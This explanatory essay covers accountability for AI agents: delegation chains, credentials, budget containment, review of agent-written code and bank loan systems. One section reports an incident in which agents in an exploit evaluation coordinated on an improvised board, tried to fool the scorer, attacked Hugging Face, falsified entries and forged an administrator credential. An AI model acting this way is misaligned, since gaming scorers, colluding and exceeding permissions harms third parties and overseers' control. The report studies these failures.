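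These features interact. A bank transfer is easy to verify, since the amount and the account number either match the invoice or don't. But if the firm checks after the money has gone, it can only learn what it has lost, so it needs to check irreversible tasks beforehand.

The proposal sets a strict rule for verifiability, called "contract-first decomposition". An agent should delegate a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely, and otherwise it should keep splitting the task until each part can be verified. For example, an agent can't easily verify an answer to "is this supplier reliable?", but it can verify the supplier's registration number and the date of its last accounts. But a supplier can pass both checks and go bankrupt a month later. Somebody still has to combine the results into an overall judgement, and splitting the task doesn't make that judgement any easier to verify.

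### Supervising a chain

Span of control is the number of subordinates one manager can oversee effectively. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many AI agents a human expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. They give no number, because it depends on the task and on how reliable the agents are.

Delegation makes this harder, because the supervisor no longer chooses how many subordinates she has. If each of her five agents starts four sub-agents, she has 25 to oversee in the same amount of time, so she has less control over each one, as the clerk did when she had twice as many invoices to approve.

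An agent that receives instructions could in principle make up for some of this by objecting to bad ones. Whether it objects depends on its zone of indifference, organisation theorists' term for the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. In current AI systems, safety training and system instructions set the limits of this zone, and the model complies with any request that doesn't clearly break a rule.

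Suppose a finance manager tells an agent to pay a supplier's overdue invoices. That agent tells a second agent to clear the supplier's open invoices, and the second tells a third to pay the full balance, which includes an invoice the firm disputes. Each instruction looks ordinary, and the third agent has no reason to refuse.

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous in its context, and to question the delegator or ask a person. They call this "dynamic cognitive friction". They accept that too many questions would lead people to approve by habit, as Claude Code's users seem to, so they want friction to increase with uncertainty and the stakes. This is difficult because an agent that has misunderstood an instruction may not be uncertain about it.

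### Permissions, monitoring and liability

Suppose a manager's agent, A, delegates a task to agent B, which delegates part of it to agent C. Under the proposal, A can hold standing permissions for routine, reversible work. For high-stakes work, it gets access only for the duration of the task, with human approval where appropriate. When B delegates to C, it passes on only the permissions C needs for its part, perhaps only the right to read certain rows of a database. A separate "meta-permission" determines whether B may grant a permission at all, since an agent that can use a tool competently may not be able to judge who else should have it.

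When A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A usually has no direct relationship with C and may be unable to monitor it. B therefore monitors C and sends A a signed report, and A monitors how well B does this. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify B's monitoring. This seems necessary because the signature shows only that B wrote the report, not that the report is correct.

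If C fails a check, stops responding or exceeds its budget, the delegator can give the task to another agent. This may happen automatically if someone can undo the failure, but a failure in a critical, irreversible task should stop the work or bring in a person. The proposal includes waiting periods and rising fees for repeated reassignment, because a task could otherwise keep moving between barely qualified agents.

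Liability follows the contracts, so if C's mistake costs A money, A claims from B, and B claims from C. In a long chain this could leave the user with no one they can usefully claim against, so Tomašev and colleagues add "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either assume full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority.

This makes sense when the agents belong to different organisations, each with money to lose. It does very little inside one firm, where A, B and C all spend the firm's money and a claim by one against another doesn't change who bears the loss. An agent that "assumes liability" also needs a person or company that will pay on its behalf. For the invoice firm, the useful part of the firebreak is the duty to stop and ask.

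Some parts of the design in *Intelligent AI Delegation* already exist. Developers build systems in which one agent directs several others, usually along fixed routes, and digital signatures are an old technology. But the full design is much larger and includes portable reputations, automatic penalties and markets where agents bid for tasks. The case for it rests on argument and on analogy with human organisations.

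### Delegation credentials

A delegation credential is a signed digital statement that a particular agent may do certain things on someone's behalf until a certain time. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which an issuer signs the credential, a holder presents it, and a verifier checks it before granting access. A registry, usually a blockchain, stores identifiers and records which credentials are no longer valid. For example, a manager could sign a credential that lets an agent buy office equipment. The agent would hold the credential, and the firm's payment system would verify it.

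The design ties the agent's actions to a responsible human, so that an owner can't later disown them. The limits are meant to stop an agent from using a permission nobody gave it, spending beyond its budget, or continuing after its time runs out, all of which the design lists as threats.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes an agent's principal, the party on whose behalf it acts, from its delegator, whoever assigned it the task. The distinction matters once the agent delegates further. If the manager's agent delegates to three sub-agents, she is the principal of all four agents but the delegator of only the first. A sub-agent's credential should identify both its principal and its delegator. Otherwise, the payment system can establish only that another agent sent it.

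A credential stops working at its end time, or earlier if the issuer revokes it. The end time applies even if nobody notices a problem, but revocation requires somebody to notice and the verifier to consult the registry. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a sudden fall in an agent's reputation score, or an alert about suspicious behaviour, should automatically cancel active permissions along the whole chain. A false alarm would then halt legitimate work throughout the chain.

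### The containment rule and a $60,000 budget

The basic limit on what an agent may pass on is the containment rule: no delegate may hold more authority than its delegator. If P(A) is the set of things that A may do, and A delegates to B, then

P(B) ⊆ P(A)

The last agent in a delegation chain can't hold a permission that the first one lacked, however long the chain is. Tomašev and colleagues go further. When agent A delegates a sub-task to agent B, they want B to receive a strict subset of A's permissions, limited to what the sub-task needs. Ferreira also includes containment of authority in his theory, which has no empirical results.

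The rule works well for permissions that don't run out. Three agents can read the same file without using it up. Money is different.

Suppose a manager grants an agent $50,000 to equip a new office, under the rule that no agent may grant a larger allowance than its own. The agent grants $20,000 to each of three sub-agents, one for furniture, one for computers and one for building work. Each grant follows the rule, but if all three sub-agents spend their full allowance, the firm is $10,000 over budget even though none of them has exceeded its limit. If each sub-agent instead grants $20,000 to each of three agents of its own, every grant still follows the rule, and the nine agents can spend $180,000 between them. Requiring each grant to be strictly smaller than the grantor's allowance hardly helps, because each sub-agent could still grant $19,999 to each of its three agents.

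The missing condition concerns the sum. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are what the three sub-agents actually spend, the firm needs

s₁ + s₂ + s₃ ≤ $50,000

The agent could meet this condition by dividing the money so that the grants never exceed the total. This is simple but wasteful. If furniture gets $20,000 and costs $9,000, the other $11,000 goes unused while the builders run short.

Alternatively, the payment system could keep one running balance for all three sub-agents and reject any payment that the balance doesn't cover. The $20,000 limits can then stay as individual caps. But the system has to set the money aside at the moment it checks the balance. Suppose $12,000 is left and two sub-agents each request a $10,000 payment. If the system checks both requests before it deducts either payment, both go through and the firm overspends by $8,000.

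A budget limit in each sub-agent's credential would not catch this, because no single agent overspends. Tomašev and colleagues propose writing permission rules as code so that an organisation can check the combined effect of many grants before deployment. This comes closer but isn't quite enough for a budget, because what remains depends on what the agents have already spent. If nobody enforces the total, the manager who authorised $50,000 will have to explain a $60,000 bill.

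Permissions that don't involve money can also combine in ways nobody intended. If one agent can read salaries, another can email outsiders, and the two can communicate, together they can leak salary data.

### Delegation that nobody authorised

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI assigned work to one another on a large scale without authority to do so. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it did not intend to release. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff of the AI evaluation organisation METR and a colleague from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging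 Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to the technical report OpenAI published the same day, 26 August, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from that group. The agents looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer and hoped to find clues about it at Hugging Face.

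A hierarchy of sorts developed. One agent, called PHASEONE[big] in METR's report, sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Other agents acted as recruiters and persuaded agents with little budget left to risk their own tasks for the group.

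PHASEONE[big] had no formal authority over any other agent but evidently had a good deal of real authority. METR thinks agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain settings, which METR did not investigate.

A wide zone of indifference doesn't fully explain what happened, because the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. Even so, over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand joined in. The version on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, includes one agent that judged the activity malicious and declined to take part. Friction of the kind Tomašev and colleagues propose is meant to make agents notice a doubtful request, but most of these agents did notice.

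### Who could have stopped it

OpenAI was responsible for the evaluation. It had switched off some safeguards in order to measure the models' full abilities, and its staff could halt the runs. They had several occasions to do so:

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Evaluations continued |
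| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run and a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of an internal service | They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | | Cyber evaluations resumed |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face came under attack | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July |
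| 19–20 July | An alert at OpenAI led responders to connect the runs with the attack | OpenAI stopped the active runs and blocked the evaluation |

OpenAI stopped the evaluation 23 days after the June alert and a week after the attack ended. The attack faded partly because many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, though METR could not establish why they did.

It is unclear who had the right to decide whether to call a halt on 27 June. OpenAI writes that on-call staff "advised" that a halt was unnecessary, whereas *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that they determined this. Advising and determining are different powers, and OpenAI has since promised to clarify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response were also unaware of the message board's existence and significance,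 although the June responders had identified it.

Ferreira distinguishes revoking an agent's mandate from shutting the agent down, and the events of 5 July show why keeping such powers separate is useful. OpenAI withdrew the agents' access to one service. Two days later it restarted the evaluations, including the impossible tasks that had led agents to misuse that service.

OpenAI has to answer for all this. The Alabama attorney general's office has sent it a subpoena, according to Axios, and other states have asked it to preserve documents. These state authorities are forums in Bovens's sense, but METR is not. OpenAI invited METR, agreed the questions with it and could remove non-public information, though METR said that OpenAI withheld nothing else important to its conclusions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under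 review as 7 to 13 July. METR's report gives a start date of 26 June, but nearly everything METR read dates from 7 July or later. METR's remit did not cover OpenAI's response to the warnings, so the timeline above relies mainly on the company's own account.

METR had about 1,300 transcripts and estimates that its data cover slightly over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents falsified some entries, apparently as small tests.

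METR also had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents, which often managed sub-agents of their own. One missed a lot of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another suggested that an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code was less worrying because other agents on the board had approved it, although none of them had the right to. Tomašev and colleagues' plan for monitoring C through B's reports would have the same problem whenever B's judgement is poor.

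### What credentials would have changed

| Question | In July 2026 | With delegation credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act? | Each agent, alone, on its own task | The same, in a signed form that other systems can check |
| Who acts? | About 700 agents, many under names they chose | Possibly the same agents, but easier to identify |
| Who must check? | OpenAI's monitoring tools and staff | Also every service that accepts the credentials |
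| Who answers for the result? | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| What record remains? | Messages and transcripts, some partly falsified | Also a signed record of who authorised whom |

Until early July, many research workloads shared one login to the internal service. Giving each agent its own credential would have helped most with identifying agents. Responders could also have more easily cut off a single agent, or everything it had delegated.

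OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July agents had set up another message board using only the basic permissions that came with their tasks. The containment rule limits which permissions an agent can pass on, but it can't prevent an agent from using its own permissions for a purpose nobody intended.

An agent that received an assignment could also have asked for the sender's credential, and PHASEONE[big] would have had no valid one to show. That might have stopped an agent that mistook a request for an order, but not those that knew the attack was out of bounds and joined anyway. The check therefore has to be in the systems that agents try to use, where an agent willing to join an attack can't skip it.

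Even there it has limits. The agents used genuine credentials that belonged to other people, and a verifier that checks only whether a credential is valid will accept it no matter who presents it. Ramil and colleagues leave compromised employee credentials and the division of internal networks to other defences. A credential system also fails if agents obtain the means to sign credentials. Axios reports that on 19 July another OpenAI model found signing material left over from earlier agent activity and used it to create a new administrator credential.

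Credentials would not have changed the decision of 27 June either, because somebody has to decide to revoke them. The on-call staff had traced the alert to the evaluation and let it continue. OpenAI's new procedure addresses this more directly. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The company is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

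OpenAI estimates, with hindsight, that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In August it was still deciding which kinds of behaviour should count as severe. If an alert like June's counts as severe, the evaluation will stop unless someone can show that it is safe to continue.

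## Reviewing and merging code written by agents

A developer who approves an agent's commands without reading them can still refuse the finished code. Software teams normally keep new code separate from the version customers use until someone has had a chance to review it, whether a colleague or an agent wrote it. The clerk at the invoice firm had no second chance, because the money left once she approved the payment.

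### From issue to deployment

Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, give the example of a small change to an order system. Every order is either "active" or "cancelled", and "cancelled" covers both orders that the customer cancelled and orders that the system closed because payment never arrived. The company wants a third status, "expired", for the unpaid orders.

On GitHub, a website where many companies keep their code, a change might begin when a developer writes an issue, which describes a task or a bug, and assigns it to a coding agent. The agent may produce a plan first. It then creates a branch, a separate copy of the code, and edits the files there, saving its edits as commits that each carry an author's name. When it has finished, it opens a pull request, which is a request to bring the branch into the main version and shows every line that would change.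 Automated checks run the team's tests. A reviewer reads the changed lines, comments on them, and either approves them or asks for something different. Somebody then merges the pull request, adding its code to the main version, and deployment puts that version into use.

An agent can quickly write the code for an "expired" order status. Wang and Liu point out that it is harder to decide what should happen if a payment arrives just after the order has expired, to tell from the old records which cancelled orders had really expired, and to know what an older version of the app will do with a status it doesn't recognise. Passing tests cover none of these problems unless somebody thought to write a test for them.

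Wang and Liu therefore distinguish carrying out a change from having the authority to accept its remaining risk. In this example, the people responsible for payments may need to accept that risk along with those responsible for orders. The theory is untested, but the distinction matters because merging is when a team takes on the risk, whether or not anyone has thought about it.

### The Accountability Event Map

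Farrag and Saber, whose preprint supplied the five questions used for each interface here, examined who is responsible at each step of this process. They compared product documentation, which describes what an agent can do and what a person has to do first, with legal terms, which allocate responsibility for the agent's output. Their archive holds 121 items, 107 of them distinct, and covers four coding tools (GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), GitHub's own controls, and 18 policy documents from seven providers.

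They call the result the Accountability Event Map. It divides the work into nine events, from task assignment to deployment, and describes each one along five dimensions: authority, execution, verification, consequence and record. These correspond in order to the five questions, but two are more specific. Execution includes the identity under which an action is recorded, and consequence covers only which party is responsible under the terms, the provider or the user.

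One example of an event is when automated checks run on a pull request from Copilot. According to GitHub's documentation, the checks don't start by default until a user with write access (permission to change the code) clicks a button. Because the product won't proceed without this step, the coder marks verification as compelled. The coder then identifies who performs the step, in this case a person. GitHub advises that person to read the code before clicking, but the button works even if they haven't.

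Here is the map for Copilot, slightly condensed. A dash means that the dimension doesn't apply to the event.

| Event | Authority | Execution | Verification | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task assignment | Users with write access | A person | – | Issue assignment |
| Plan approval | Agent produces the plan | – | Possible, but nothing waits for it | Plan visible in the session |
| Writing the change | – | Agent as author, person as co-author | – | Signed commit with a link to the session log |
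| Opening the pull request | Agent | Agent | – | Pull request |
| Running checks | – | – | Compelled by default: a person approves first | – |
| Review | – | – | Advised | A comment, if anyone submits one |
| Approval | Neither the agent nor the person who assigned the task | A different person | Compelled: the agent can't approve its own work | Entry for a submitted review |
| Merge | People only | – | Compelled: the agent can't merge its own work | Merge event |
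| Deployment | Named reviewers | – | Compelled if the team sets it up | Deployment approval |

The table leaves out consequence because it falls on the user in every row. Farrag and Saber coded it once per provider, since none of the terms allocates responsibility event by event. They searched all 18 policy documents for words naming the nine events. Five events, including review and merge, weren't mentioned, and the words for the other four appeared only in unrelated senses, such as the assignment of a licence.

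Describing merging as "people only" also needs a qualification. According to a GitHub page outside the archive, a user of the Copilot app can tell an agent session to fix whatever is blocking a pull request and merge it as soon as the rules allow. A person still gives the instruction, but may do so before the final code exists.

### Whether a check is compulsory, and who performs it

Farrag and Saber sort oversight checks on a grid. They started with the kind of single scale that oversight frameworks often use, from enforced through advised to absent. They replaced it when they found a product that didn't fit because it enforced a check but had software perform it.

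| | A person performs the check | Software performs the check |
|---|---|---|
| **Work can't proceed without it** | Approving an agent's pull request before checks run (Copilot); approving a deployment (Devin) | Approving low-risk pull requests (Cursor); required automated tests |
| **Work can proceed without it** | Reading the code before merging, where the documentation only advises it | Bugbot, Cursor's AI reviewer, which flags problems in pull requests |

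A manager who uses the grid knows to ask who does the reviewing when told that review is "mandatory". The grid doesn't measure how good the check is. It puts a test written years ago in the same cell as an AI model that judges each change afresh, and it counts a person who approves a change without reading it as having checked it.

Some of Farrag and Saber's placements are also debatable. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved. The classifier is a model, but they put the mechanism in the human column because a person has to override the block before the merge can go ahead.

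Farrag and Saber classified 18 mechanisms in detail, and 15 of them require a check. But teams can turn on, turn off or in some cases bypass 13 of those 15. For nine, the vendor's documentation doesn't clearly state whether the mechanism is on by default, so Farrag and Saber had to infer it. A firm that reads the documentation before buying may therefore learn which mechanisms are available but not which will be on by default.

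### Cursor's terms and Cursor's approvals

Under Cursor's terms of service, the user is responsible for evaluating any suggestion before relying on it, and bears the risk. Cursor also offers PR Routing & Approval, which rates each pull request and can approve those that fall within the approval criteria and maximum risk level the user has set. It withholds approval if an AI reviewer has reported a problem that needs human attention. Cursor warns in its documentation that the product doesn't replace a full code review.

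The user has a duty to evaluate each change, and the provider sells software that does the evaluating. The two are legally compatible, at least on an ordinary reading of the contract, because the user can delegate the work and still hold the duty. Farrag and Saber accept that, but they are concerned that nobody can tell from the resulting approval whether a person or the software judged the code.

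GitHub's audit log has a field that marks whether an AI agent performed an action. But the log's entry for a submitted review has no field for whether the reviewer approved the change or only commented, or for what the reviewer examined. Cursor's automations can run under the account of the person who configured them, and Farrag and Saber found no page confirming that GitHub would mark an approval made this way as an agent's. An approval may therefore appear under a developer's account even though she never opened the code.

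They found no record in any of the four tools showing that the user had carried out the duty to check. Even before coding agents existed, an approval didn't show how closely the reviewer had read, but the person approving a change used to be someone who could have understood it. Cursor is also no longer the only tool that can approve pull requests. On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced that administrators could let Copilot's code review approve them, though the setting is off by default.

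A customer's contractual duty to review an agent's code depends on which terms they agreed to. GitHub's terms for individual users require them to review, test and validate output before using it. Farrag and Saber found no such requirement in the three documents they searched for customers with volume licences, who probably run the most agents. Other law may still require these customers to review output.

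### How far to trust the map

A second person, working without sight of the original answers, re-coded 25 decisions about these mechanisms and agreed on 23. Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce, was 0.81 for whether a mechanism compels a check and 0.75 for who performs it. With only 13 and 12 decisions behind them, those values are imprecise: the 95 per cent intervals start at 0.44 and 0.28. Both disagreements concerned the rule that Copilot can't approve or merge its own work. The second coder couldn't find the rule in the archive, and he was right, because the page had failed to download. (The authors then retrieved it, and it did contain the rule.)

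Claims that something was missing from a vendor's documentation fared much worse. The first version of the map contained eight, and later readers refuted five. One of the five was that Claude Code's documentation described nothing that would hold back a merge, but a third coder, who read every page in the set, found the auto-mode block.

The finding that no record shows that the user fulfilled their duty is a claim of the same kind. It has been checked more closely, since two people read the vendors' pages in full, but Farrag and Saber themselves propose judging it by the survival rate of three in eight. It seems likely to hold for the audit log, because GitHub lists the log's fields, and is less certain for four products whose documentation keeps changing.

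Documents also can't show what teams do in practice. A team may read every line of an agent's code when no rule requires it, or approve the code without reading it when review is compulsory. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) manually inspected 717 agent-written pull requests from popular open-source projects. Of the 364 that were merged, 288 (79.1 per cent) had no visible round of feedback and revision and no visible correction by the reviewer. Reviewers got the agent to revise its code in 28 cases and fixed the code themselves in another 28. The records for the remaining 20 were missing or ambiguous.

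A merge without revision may only mean that the agent got the code right first time, so the 79.1 per cent doesn't measure careless review. The gaps in the record are clearer for rejected pull requests. Peralta and colleagues could find no reason for 117 of 353 rejections (33.1 per cent), so in those cases an agent's owner couldn't learn from the project's history what was wrong with the code, or whether anything was.

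### When output outgrows understanding

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that a properly functioning process produces this kind of approval once agents write enough code. In their terms, a person has authority over a decision if she has the formal right to make it. She has capacity if, in the time available, she can understand what the change does and how it might fail well enough to take responsibility for it. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision takes effect and nobody has both authority and capacity.

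In such a vacuum, nobody who could have stopped the change understood it. This goes further than an authority-accountability mismatch, in which someone else may still control the decision. The reviewer would point to the passing tests, but those cover only what somebody had specified. The reviewer may well still take the blame, as in a moral crumple zone.

The argument compares G, the number of decisions that need approval each month, with H, the number that reviewers can properly verify in that time. Agents can raise G almost without limit by working in parallel, but H grows, at best, only with the number of reviewers. Reviewers can understand everything they approve as long as G does not exceed H. Once G exceeds H by a large enough factor, which depends on the team and its tools, they rely instead on signals such as a green tick beside the tests. Romanchuk and Bondar call this "ritual review".

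In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company where the average developer's output grew between early 2025 and April 2026. Their data provide realistic numbers for a calculation, which also assumes that each reviewer checks one colleague's work, reads ten lines a minute, and had just enough time to read everything in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
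|---|---|---|
| Pull requests a month | 21.2 | 43.4 |
| Lines changed a month | 5,246 | 12,505 |
| Average lines per pull request | 247 | 288 |
| Minutes needed for each | 25 | 29 |
| Minutes available for each | 25 | 12 |

The reviewer has about 8.7 hours a month in both periods, but by April 2026 she would need nearly 21. She can properly read 18 pull requests and receives 43, so G is about 2.4 times H. If her time doesn't change, she can read 42 per cent of the lines, whatever her reading speed. A few very large pull requests raise the averages. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which is still short. But reading the lines is only part of the job, since she couldn't learn from them what happens when a payment arrives after an order has expired.

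Romanchuk and Bondar also claim that adding automated checks makes the vacuum worse. More checks produce more green ticks, and a busy reviewer looks at those instead of the code because they take less time. This is a plausible account of who understands the change, but Romanchuk and Bondar don't argue that the software gets worse. A test can catch a fault even if nobody has read the code, and in Anthropic's planted-command test a classifier was far better than people at stopping dangerous commands. Adding automated checks can therefore improve safety while weakening accountability.

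They also describe the change as a sudden transition, after which verification can't be partly preserved. This is harder to accept, because a reviewer with 12 minutes for each change could read the payment code in full and approve the spelling corrections with little checking. In Aghion and Tirole's model, too, the attention a superior gives each subordinate falls gradually as the number of subordinates grows. The paper contains no data that would settle whether the transition is sudden.

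If agents produce changes faster than people can verify them, a firm has three choices. It can limit the agents' output to what people can verify. It can make somebody responsible for a whole batch or system instead of each change. Or it can let the software deploy changes itself and accept liability as an organisation, without holding an individual responsible for each decision.

### A company that doubled its output

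The company that He and colleagues studied sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months, with the help of AI. He and colleagues obtained data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. For the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, the monthly average rose from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3, or 2.09 times the baseline. (The 43.4 in the calculation above comes from the study's separate breakdown of lines and files.)

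AI use probably accounts for only part of this increase. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company each month, the main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Reviewers had to deal with the whole increase, whatever its cause. The company's total volume grew to 3.1 times the baseline while the number of people reviewing grew to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review.

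| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People did more review work even though the share of pull requests they commented on fell. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. If the "before" shares hold for early 2025, people commented on 39 of the 100 and later on about 65 of the 310. That increase of two-thirds is close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

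The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while her approvals without comment roughly doubled. This is good evidence for Romanchuk and Bondar's premise that human capacity is more or less fixed per person. It is weaker evidence for ritual review, since a reviewer who approves without comment may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong.

Some of the findings suggest that people didn't simply approve whatever the agents produced. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written drew about 9 per cent more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20 per cent longer between the first human review and the merge. Late in the period, the company began to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. That resembles the third of Romanchuk and Bondar's choices, although He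 and colleagues don't report whether anyone at the company formally accepted responsibility for the results.

He and colleagues could distinguish silent approvals from commented reviews in pull-request histories that went back more than two years, so approvals seem to remain on record longer than audit log entries, which GitHub keeps for 180 days. This qualifies Farrag and Saber's conclusion, based on that limit, that after seven months the published record can't establish who endorsed a change. An approval still doesn't show whether the person read the code.

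### What merge and revert rates can show

Despite this, the company's usual measures of quality changed little. The merge rate gradually fell from 91 to 85 per cent. Reverts (pull requests that undo an earlier change) stayed flat as a share of the total.

The merge rate is the less informative of the two measures. It measures how often pull requests are approved and merged, and the company had changed the approval process. The rate would go up if reviewers approved everything without reading it.

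Reverts are better evidence because they happen after the merge, when the code has had a chance to fail. If the loss of human review had let through a large number of changes that visibly broke the product, developers would have had to revert many of them. They evidently didn't, so a sudden collapse in quality is unlikely.

But a revert requires somebody to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of repairing it. Undiscovered security holes don't lead to reverts, and neither does code that works but that nobody will understand in two years. In the "expired" example, the company might discover months later that it had been keeping late payments for orders it had closed. By then other code would depend on the new status, so a developer would write a fix instead of reverting the change.

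The study's model estimates that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown to 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds. The researchers couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones, but they checked whether developers opened more fixes in the week after merging AI-written code. Fixes rose by 5.3 percentage points, but new features also rose, by 4.8 points, so the developers seem simply to have been busier. The test was rough because the study had no data on which files each change touched.

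The revert rate may also have stayed flat because human review never caught many faults. Farrag and Saber cite an older study at Microsoft by Bacchelli and Bird in which only 14 per cent of 570 review comments concerned defects. However, McIntosh and colleagues found more post-release defects in the parts of three open-source projects where few people had taken part in review. If the Microsoft figure is typical, most of what the company lost was shared knowledge of the code. That loss would not show up in the revert rate, but developers need this knowledge when they are asked to explain a failure.

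### Keeping control of what enters production

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a woman with no formal training in software engineering who used coding agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice. The platform handled scheduling and payroll and helped with notes. She was in charge of the work but was never going to read the code. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and examined six months of project records.

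She would describe a feature and approve or revise the agent's proposed approach. The agent wrote the code, the project's tests ran, and a separate agent reviewed the result without seeing the conversation that had produced it. The change then went to staging, a private copy of the system where she could try it. Nothing reached production, the live system, until she approved it. The coding agents had no access to production data. They could suggest lessons for later sessions, but she decided which to keep.

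By Romanchuk and Bondar's definition, she lacked the capacity to answer for most of these changes because she couldn't reconstruct what the code did. That definition seems too strict for a scheduling page. She could book an appointment in staging, check whether it appeared on the right day, and reject the change if it didn't. She understood how the page behaved, which is what she had authority over. For an order system, someone in her position could let an order expire, send a late payment and watch what happened, but only if she thought to test that case.

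The definition fits much better where she couldn't judge the result by looking at it. For example, she relied on monitoring software to tell whether a backup was usable, but several of the monitors checked only that steps in the backup process had taken place. An audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result, so if two of ten checks never ran and the other eight passed, it would show 100 per cent.

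She learned to test her checks by having faults put into the system on purpose and seeing whether the relevant check failed. Ferris and Bonilla also compared her checks with four outside sets of security requirements and found that they covered 69 of 84 items. That is respectable for someone without training, but it doesn't establish that the platform was secure or that it complied with health-privacy law. The reviewing agents came from the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same faults it did. The case also can't show that her method produces fewer faults than ordinary review, because she was the only operator and had helped to design the arrangement under study.

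The five questions have clearer answers here than at the larger company. Agents could propose changes, but only she could release them. Agents did the work, other agents and automated tests checked the code, and she checked the behaviour. Because she approved each release, she would be the first to have to explain a failure. The process left decision logs, audit reports and incident records, with gaps where a check had silently stopped.

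The worst incident came from a monitor that could act without her approval. It mistook a long-running but legitimate job for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform. If the monitor had only been able to alert her, it would still have been wrong about the job, but she could have let the job finish.

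## Loan decisions that bank staff must explain

The woman who ran the healthcare platform could reject any change before it reached production, but bank employees often cannot overrule an automated underwriting system, the software that decides whether an applicant qualifies for a loan. The employee submits the application and passes on the system's approval or refusal, and the customer then asks the employee to explain it.

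Lee and colleagues interviewed five people in this position in the United States: two bankers, two branch managers and a loan officer. Each interview lasted about an hour and a half, took place at work and included a demonstration of the system. The other 11 participants worked in healthcare or management. People needed different things from an AI system depending on who made the decision and who had to answer for it.

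### Three roles for AI at work

| Role of the AI | Example | Who decides | What the worker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Software flags an anomaly on a scan | The radiologist | Ways to check the output against her own judgement |
| Arbiter | An underwriting system refuses a loan | The system | Reasons she can pass on, and a way to put in missing facts |
| Manager | A scheduling system assigns staff to stations | The system, unless someone justifies departing from it | A way to see and challenge its patterns over time |

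An AI "manager" can constrain people's decisions without giving orders. One recruiting director kept the formal authority to depart from his software's recommendation, but doing so became harder because he then had to explain himself to his team.

Lee and colleagues call all these systems agents because they play a consequential part in the work, but many are not agents in the technical sense. Some use rule-based reasoning, and a program that applies fixed rules to a form doesn't choose steps towards a goal. This makes little difference to the customer or the banker, since a fixed formula can take over a decision as completely as an agent can.

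### What the bank staff described

One banker said that customers brought their questions to her and never to the system: "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". She wanted to know which "levers" would turn a refusal into an approval. A branch manager said that the system did the old work faster and did more of it, but left staff without information they needed to help customers.

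The loan officer saw educating clients as part of his job, but this was difficult when the system returned only "no" or "refer with caution". One client referred a friend whose situation was very similar. The system approved one of them and refused the other, and the officer could only apologise.

Both branch managers also described refusals of customers who had gone bankrupt because of a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. The managers thought the cause of the bankruptcy should be taken into account, but the system gave them few ways to add this context or change the recommendation.

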